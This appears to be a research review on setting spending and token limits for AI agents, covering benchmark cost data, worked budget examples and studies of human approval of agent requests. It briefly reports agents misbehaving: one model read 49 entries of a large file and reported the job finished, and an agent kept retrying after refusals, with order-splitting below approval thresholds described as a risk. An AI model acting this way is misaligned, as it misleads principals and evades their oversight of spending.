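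Other ways of telling the model about its token cap did no better. When the model had only enough tokens for one attempt, success was 4.2 points lower with the cap stated in the prompt than with the placebo. Success was 58.0% with a countdown after every attempt and 58.7% with an unrelated line in the same place. With three other wordings, including an instruction to plan the work, success ranged from 54.3% to 58.7%. These smaller comparisons could have missed a modest effect, but a large one looks unlikely.

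It's less clear why the unrelated sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues tested only one such sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have changed how the model worked. They suggest repeating the test with several different sentences.

The result is hard to apply to longer tasks, because a model repairing a short program has almost no way to economise. It must write out the whole program on each attempt, so two attempts cost about the same whether or not it knows that it has only two. An agent working on a large software project could use that knowledge, for instance by reading fewer files or running a cheaper test first. Larger models may also follow budget instructions more reliably than the two small ones in the experiment. Nabi and colleagues had planned to run their main test with a leading commercial model on faults in real software projects, but they could not afford the cloud computing.

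Telling an agent its spending limit could help even though telling it a token cap didn't. A model is poor at judging how many tokens it has left, but an agent with $40 left and a $30 item in its basket can work out exactly what it can still afford. Nabi and colleagues make a similar point about limits on the number of actions, which an agent can count.

### Whether agents foresee that they will run out

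An agent that knew early that its budget was too small could stop or ask for more before wasting what it had. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models of early 2026 could make that judgement.

Researchers let an agent work without a budget and recorded what each step cost. Then they replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or answer that the task was impossible. The researchers could check every answer because they knew how the run had ended. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, questions that required a search for information, and repairs to real software.

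The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that later failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly warned of failure in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Models that were better at a task weren't much better at predicting its cost. On the software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 71.9%, but its predicted range contained the true remaining cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant had a success rate of 57.8%, and its range contained the true remaining cost 44.3% of the time.

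Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures come from replayed runs. A working system would also use tokens to query the model at every step.

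This suggests that stopping a run on evidence that it's failing should reduce success less than stopping every run at the same total. The cap in the program-repair experiment lowered success by 20 points because it stopped promising and hopeless runs alike. The tasks and models differ too much to compare the two figures directly.

BAGEN's Warehouse task comes closer to purchasing. The agent manages a company's stock over a simulated 24 weeks and decides what to buy, with limits on money, time and storage space. Lin and colleagues set the targets so that about half were achievable, and tested how well the agents could predict which ones. They did not test whether agents did better with a larger purchasing budget.

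Their results suggest that predicting spending may not require a language model. A simple projection, which assumes that the agent will keep spending at the same average rate, was often about as good as the agents' own forecasts, though the agents were usually better at forecasting storage use. Ordinary code that monitors a purchasing agent's spending could make the same projection with very little computation.

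### What stopped agents achieve without the cap

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs too large to do in the obvious way. One job was to judge how well each of 2.6 million products matched a shopper's search. Asking Claude Opus 5 about every product would have cost an estimated $17,273. Each agent had only 10 hours and five million tokens, with each kind of token weighted by its cost, so it had to find a cheaper method, such as training a small model or writing a program.

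A budget this tight can be worth the loss in quality. On the product searches, Opus 5 spent $26.28 on average and kept about 82% of the score it would have got by answering every question itself. Changing its method cut the cost by a factor of more than 600. If it had tried to answer every question itself under a cap, it would have had to stop after a small fraction of the products.

The researchers ran 10 models twice on each of three jobs. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent scored below the range that the same model achieved by answering a sample of questions one at a time. The token budget stopped 21 runs, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file of answers.

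The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and their instructions warned that the run would end when it was gone. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples through paid calls to the model. The budget ran out soon afterwards. This fits Nabi and colleagues' finding that information about a budget isn't enough, though Sonthalia and colleagues didn't test agents without that information for comparison.

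To find out what the cap had cost, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 stopped runs from the beginning. They still stated the budget but no longer ended the run when the agent exceeded it. Some results improved greatly:

| Model and job | Average score with the cap | Average score after the repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
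| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 |

On detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol went from a worthless result to a fairly good one. On matching products to searches, it still scored only about half as high as when it answered directly.

Overall, however, removing the cap barely changed the results. After the repeats, 47 of the 60 runs still fell below the model's range for direct answers, compared with 48 before. Most of the weak runs had never reached the cap. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of entries, read only the first 49, treated them as the whole file and reported the job finished with about 99% of its budget unused.

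Luck may also explain part of the improvements. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the runs that the cap had stopped, and runs chosen because they went badly tend to go better the second time. To measure the effect of the cap, they would also have had to repeat those runs with the cap in place.

### When more steps or dollars help

Raising a limit helps only if the agent has something useful left to do. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CLASHarness* by comparing limits of 20 and 40 steps on computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated reports, such as that a faulty software release works. The researchers' own worked solutions took about 10 steps on average and never more than 18, so an efficient agent could finish any task within 20 steps.

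Claude Opus 5 gained less than two percentage points from the extra steps, because it had almost never reached the lower limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate rose from 12.8% to 29.2%, but a further increase to 60 steps raised it only to 30.7%. Raising the limit also cut its cost per solved task by 21%, to $3.50. The tight limit had wasted money by stopping the agent on many tasks after most of the work had been paid for.

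At the lower limit of 20 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks and solved only 3.0%, largely because it repeated the same actions. It cost $39.54 per solved task, compared with $0.72 for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Lai and colleagues set Gemini 3.5 Flash to reason less before each action, it solved 13.5% of tasks within the same limit, at a lower total cost. A principal who looked only at how often the agent ran out of steps might have raised its budget instead of changing this setting.

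It also matters whether a limit counts tokens or dollars. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, tested a system in which the model writes the program that controls its own run. With GPT-5.4, this system used about a quarter as many tokens as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but the difference in cost was smaller. When O'Connor raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the system used about a third fewer tokens in total but cost more. A token cap would therefore have been easier to meet at the more expensive setting.

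When extra steps help, the benefit often levels off quickly. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research questions that require evidence from several places, allowed them 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Success rose when the limit increased from 5 to 10 calls, but hardly rose from 10 to 15. By then, most failures came from misreading the evidence or failing to connect it, and further searches didn't fix this.

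Several studies estimate the effect of a lower budget without running the agent again. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), agents wrote and updated software tests with a budget of about $3 per task. The researchers then counted every run that cost more than $1 as a failure. On writing new tests, this lowered the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Code from 70.6% to 44.2%, and that of SWE-Agent, a different agent program using the same underlying model, from 59.5% to 18.8%. The software around a model can therefore matter a lot under a tight budget. *SceneActBench* (2026) applied the same method to work on three-dimensional scenes, using limits on steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points when the limit increased from 10 to 150 steps. The gain averaged 51.3 points on camera tasks, but some agents scored slightly worse with more steps on tasks with articulated objects.

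This method shows what recorded runs had achieved by the time they reached a given cost, but not what an agent would do under a real limit, because it might work differently if it had to finish sooner.

*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) shows that agents can often exceed a budget without getting much better results. The agents in this study answered questions by searching a long record of past conversations. The researchers took 4,485 runs in which one small model had made exactly two searches under a low limit, and ran the same questions again with up to six steps. In the new runs, 37.65% went over a budget of two searches, but the extra searching raised the share of correct final answers by only 1.71 points. Most of the runs that went over had been wrong after two searches and were still wrong after more.

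### Hard mathematics at $300 a problem

The tasks so far cost a few dollars at most, apart from the large sorting jobs. In research mathematics, nobody knows in advance whether a task will cost $50 or $1,000, or whether the agent can do it at all.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem and limited each attempt to $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

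The $300 had to cover both finding the proof and writing it in Lean, and the writing can be the larger job. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. An agent could therefore have the right idea for a proof but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

A pricing error produced an accidental test of a higher limit. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged each attempt at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. With the extra money, Astra solved one more problem, for $405, but Epoch AI left that solution out of the official score. This was an imperfect test, because Astra could see the mistaken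 figure for its remaining budget and may have planned around it.

Epoch AI also made many further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up. Taking all attempts together, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
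| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

The $300 limit was enough for problems 74 and 126 every time. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than that, so they are the clearest cases of tasks that needed a larger budget. Even with a larger budget, most attempts at problems 548 and 571 failed.

The attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI puts the original benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 budgets of $300, but the pricing error implies that Astra's run cost about $37,000. On either figure, the three additional problems cost more than $60,000 each. They took both more attempts and larger budgets, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed.

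The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of the money spent. Nearly all the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. A budget of $1,400 per attempt would have been cheap if someone had known in advance which attempts would succeed. Without that knowledge, raising the limit also means spending more on attempts that have no chance of success.

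The cost of solving the same problem also varied widely, from $47 to $271 when Astra disproved problem 74. Judging by the recorded costs, a $100 limit would have allowed two of its six solutions, and a $200 limit would have allowed four. A single failure under a cap may therefore mean only that the agent was unlucky.

Repeated failure also doesn't show that a task is beyond AI. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI that month. So at least 12 problems on which Astra had spent its whole budget without success had solutions that someone could find within weeks. It's hard to tell whether Astra would have found them with a larger budget, because AI companies have disclosed little about how much computing their mathematical results required.

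## How can limits be set so that long tasks still get finished?

Setting a spending limit for a long task means balancing the risk that the agent wastes money on work that never succeeds against the risk that it abandons work a little more money would have finished.

### A cap on one stage

The figures in this example are invented. An agent collects data for one stage of a project and pays for each request, so nobody knows what the stage will cost until it is finished. The cost is $10 with probability 0.80, $30 with probability 0.15 and $150 with probability 0.05. An unfinished stage is worth nothing. Without a cap, the mean cost is

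0.80 × $10 + 0.15 × $30 + 0.05 × $150 = $20.

A $30 cap lowers mean spending per stage from $20 to $14 and the completion rate from 100% to 95%. The principal saves an average of $6 per stage but loses one stage in 20, so the cap is worthwhile only if a finished stage is worth less than $6 ÷ 0.05 = $120.

Comparing the value of the result with the remaining cost gives the same answer more quickly. If the agent has spent $30 and still hasn't finished, this must be one of the $150 stages, so finishing it will cost another $120. The first $30 is gone whatever the principal decides, so the stage is worth finishing only if the result is worth at least $120.

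| Cap | Mean spending | Stages finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $10.00 | 80% |
| $30 | $14.00 | 95% |
| $100 | $17.50 | 95% |
| None | $20.00 | 100% |

With a $100 cap, the agent finishes no more stages than with a $30 cap but spends $3.50 more on average, because it gets two thirds of the way through the $150 stages before the cap stops it.

The calculation is simpler if the seller states the price in advance. If the issuer declines a $150 purchase, the agent spends nothing, so the cap is worthwhile whenever the item is worth less than $150 to the principal.

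In practice, the principal has to estimate the probabilities. Agents forecast their own costs poorly, so records of earlier runs are probably a better guide. But a run that stopped at a $30 cap shows only that the stage would have cost more than $30. The principal has to let a few trial runs continue past the cap to find out whether the stage costs $35 or $150.

### Five stages and one budget

Suppose the task has five such stages, all necessary, and the cost of one doesn't affect the cost of another. The principal is willing to spend $200 in total.

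With a $40 ceiling on each stage, the task finishes only if none of the five stages costs $150. The probability of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%.

With one shared budget of $200, the agent can also afford a single $150 stage if the other four cost $10 each, for a total of $190. This happens with probability 5 × 0.05 × 0.80⁴, or 10.2%, which raises the share of tasks that finish to 87.6%. The shared budget does better than a split one because money left over from cheap stages can pay for an expensive one.

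| Limit | Tasks finished | Mean spending per task | Highest spending on one stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 for each stage | 77.4% | $65.60 | $40 |
| $200 shared | 87.6% | $95.13 | $150 |
| $210 shared | 95.3% | $96.36 | $150 |
| None | 100% | $100.00 | $150 |

Under the shared budget, an agent stuck in a loop during the first stage could spend the whole $200 there, compared with $40 under the ceilings. Mean spending also rises by almost $30 a task, or about $288 for each additional task finished.

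In 7.7% of tasks, one stage costs $150, another costs $30 and the rest cost $10 each, for a total of $210. A $200 budget stops these tasks $10 short of finishing. Raising it to $210 lets them finish and adds only $1.24 to mean spending. The principal couldn't have known this in advance without knowing the exact probabilities, but could easily have agreed to the extra $10 if the agent had asked.

The costs of real stages may not be independent. If a project is expensive because its subject is obscure, several stages are likely to be expensive, and one shared budget will help less.

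### Alerts before the limit

An alert gives the principal a chance to add money before the agent runs out. In Stripe's documented set-up for agent cards, the developer's software adds up payments as Stripe approves them and notifies the cardholder when the total reaches a threshold, such as 80% of the monthly limit. The card in the sample code has a $500 limit, so the alert would come at $400. Stripe suggests the software could adjust the limit at that point instead. The sample code lowers it to $400, which would stop the agent immediately.

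The agent has to send the alert while it still has enough money to keep working until somebody responds. If it spends *r* dollars an hour and a response takes *t* hours, it needs *r* × *t* dollars in reserve. With a $200 budget, an agent that spends $10 an hour and may wait four hours for an answer should send the alert when it has $40 left, after spending 80% of the budget.

People may take longer than four hours to respond. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. People may well answer a payment alert on their phone faster than they review code. But if they took 13.5 hours, the agent in the example would have to send the alert after spending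 only $65 of its $200, when it might be too early to tell whether the task was in trouble.

Spending alone is also a poor measure of progress. An agent that has spent $160 has enough left if one stage remains, but may run out if three do. A useful alert therefore includes which stages are complete.

Agents can also check their limits before they begin a task. With Stripe's Link wallet, an agent can look up how much remains of its per-transaction, daily and 30-day limits, according to *Enable agents to spend*. Telling a model its token budget did not help in experiments, so ordinary code, rather than the model, should probably compare the remaining amount with the task's expected cost.

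### Releasing the money in stages

The principal can instead release the money as the work progresses. In the five-stage example, the agent might receive $40 at the start of each stage and keep whatever it doesn't spend. A fault in the first stage could then cost at most $40. But only 79.4% of tasks would finish, because the agent could afford a $150 stage only if it came last, after four cheap ones.

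More of these tasks could finish if a person could release money set aside for later stages early. That person would have to check that the agent had completed each stage, and would decide under some pressure. For example, a principal who has already paid for a nonrefundable flight will find it hard to refuse the money for the hotel.

Link releases money one purchase at a time, after the customer approves it. The agent must give an explanation of at least 100 characters, and if the amount goes up, the customer must approve again.

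Slow customer responses are a problem here too. According to Stripe's guide, the customer has 30 minutes to respond, while Link's help page lists 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another. The command-line tool stops checking for a response after 10 minutes by default, so an agent could stop waiting while the customer still has 20 minutes to approve.

### Asking a person about larger payments

Most long tasks include many routine payments and a few unusual ones, and a principal may want to approve only the unusual ones. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) works through such a system for a hypothetical company, presenting a design rather than a trial. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the technology.

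In one example, a finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice without asking for approval. It then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, which the director and a second person must approve. They approve a digital fingerprint of the exact payment, including the recipient's account, so a change to that account would require new approvals.

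Approving the $50,000 payment doesn't raise the agent's standing limits of $5,000 and $25,000, which still apply to its next proposal. If the company had instead raised the limit on a card to let the payment through, somebody would have had to remember to lower it again. But because each approval covers only one payment, a task that needs ten payments of $6,000 would require ten approvals.

Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop authorised people from approving a fraudulent invoice or colluding. The value of an approval therefore depends on the approver's judgement.

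### How carefully people check

Experiments suggest that people approve many requests they should deny. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests involving email, documents and procurement. Half of the 960 requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Participants approved 55% of these with an ordinary prompt, which briefly described the next action, and 24% with the best display, which showed the original restriction beside the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps.

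With the better display, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt, and participants refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving people more information. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the better display could be due to chance.

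A request for payment approval should show how much the agent has already spent and why, as well as the next amount. An agent that splits a $5,000 purchase into ten payments of $500 would then be easier to catch. The figures should come from the payment system's records rather than the agent's own report, which may be wrong.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who didn't work in software supervised an imaginary agent through a day of errands and travel. One group of 35 set general rules in advance, and 31 of them chose "ask" as the rule for spending money. The agent then tried to buy two things nobody had requested, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of those 31 people, 19 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass.

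In another group, which had to approve all 18 of the agent's actions, about a third of participants approved each of these purchases. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Yan assigned some of the rule-setting participants after the initial random assignment, so the difference between the groups is less reliable than the finding that many people in both groups approved purchases they hadn't asked for. Participants might also have been more careful with real money.

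Users seem to become less attentive as permission requests accumulate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

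Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose from a mistake, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Still, the results are a reason not to ask someone to approve dozens of small purchases.

People may pay more attention when reviewing a whole plan than when reviewing individual requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that they were better at finding dangerous steps in plans. But approving a plan with a $200 budget takes one decision instead of the hundreds needed to approve every ten-cent data request. Link's home page advertises approval of a whole budget, although its help page describes only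 approval of each purchase.

A company can also test whether its approvers notice errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving them deliberately incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. For example, a finance team could occasionally receive a fake invoice for $900 from a supplier it has never used.

An agent may keep trying after its request is refused. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant described an agent that tried another approach after several refusals. They couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary they had tried to set. A purchasing agent might similarly split a refused order into two that each fall below the approval threshold.

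### How much autonomy people accept

People say they want to approve agents' purchases, even though they check approval requests poorly. In Visa's survey of US consumers, 60% wouldn't let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. Mastercard's May 2026 report, *The race for intent, consent*, states that 9% of consumers are open to autonomous purchases within limits they set. It attributes the figure to a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture. Mastercard sells tools meant to make agents' payments more trustworthy, so a low figure supports its sales pitch.

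Finance officers also seem more comfortable letting AI recommend changes than make them. In PYMNTS's survey, 52% of chief financial officers would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash reserves or payment timing, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

These surveys measure what people say they would accept, and a principal who insists on approving every purchase may still approve most of them in a few seconds each. Approvals therefore work best under a hard cap that no single click can raise, so that the principal loses at most the amount of the cap even if a careless approver accepts everything.

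### Asking early

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that send questions to the same busy person. In their procurement example, an agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can search past orders or ask the manager. If it asks at once, it can collect suppliers' prices while it waits. The more work it can do without the answer, the more it may gain from asking early.

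The agents compete for the manager's attention, so the model also selects which question the manager should answer first. Across 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' method reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. These costs include delays, searches and interruptions. The study assumes that the manager always answers correctly, which the approval experiments suggest is too optimistic.

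The timing argument should also apply to permission to spend, although the model deals with missing information. In a five-stage task with a four-hour wait before each stage, an agent that asks for money only when it needs it waits 20 hours in total. If it asks for the third stage's money while working on the second, it can keep working during most of that stage's four-hour wait.

An agent can also ask for approval too early, before it knows the price. In Stripe's sample code for Link, the approved card expires 12 hours after the agent creates the request, so an agent that asked a day ahead would have to ask again.

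### Raising limits for agents with a good record

A principal could start an agent with a $50 limit and raise it to $100 after 20 good purchases, so the agent would need fewer approvals over time. Link's spending limit may similarly vary with the customer's purchase behaviour and the agent they use. The limit resets daily, and customers can't have it increased.

But a short record is weak evidence. An agent that made no mistakes in 50 purchases could still have an error rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. In the invented example, an agent has a 36% chance of completing 20 stages without encountering one that costs $150. It is also hard to predict from $20 purchases how the agent would handle a $2,000 one, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

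The record may also be misleading if it consists of a person's approvals. In the code-review study, Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, but reviewers may also have become less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working. In that case, software that raised the limit after every 20 approvals would let the agent spend more while its principal was paying less attention.

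A better record would count purchases that somebody checked after delivery. The principal can also raise the limit only for purchases like those in the record, for instance to $100 at the same office supplier but not at new shops. Blackburn and colleagues are stricter and do not treat any earlier approval as a reason to trust the agent with something that approval didn't cover.

### Stopping so that work can resume

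An agent that can save its work does not have to abandon a task when it reaches a limit. In the first example, the agent could stop at $30, save the data it had bought and ask the principal for another $120 to finish. Starting again would cost $150, so a stage worth $130 would be worth finishing only if the agent could resume it.

Payment systems do not always preserve a purchase this way. When a Link purchase runs into trouble, the same spend request can continue only after an extra identity check by the card's issuer. If a shop tries to charge more than the approved amount, the agent has to create a new request. Asking for an increase before using the card is better, because the original approval normally remains usable if Link can't raise the amount.

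Resuming a task also creates a risk of paying twice. When an approved purchase doesn't complete, Link tells customers to check both their Link activity and the shop's order history. If there is no order, it tells them to contact Link support before approving another request for the same purchase.

A person who takes over a task from an agent needs enough information to continue it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long the person takes to gain competent control, whether the saved state survives the handover, and what the agent does in the meantime. For a purchasing task, the saved state would have to include completed orders, pending payments and the money left.

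Even if the agent's work is saved, prices and stock can change while the task is paused. A hotel room may be gone by the time the principal approves more money, leaving them with a flight they can't use. The agent can avoid this by reserving a refundable room before it buys a nonrefundable flight. If the money then runs out, the principal can cancel the room.
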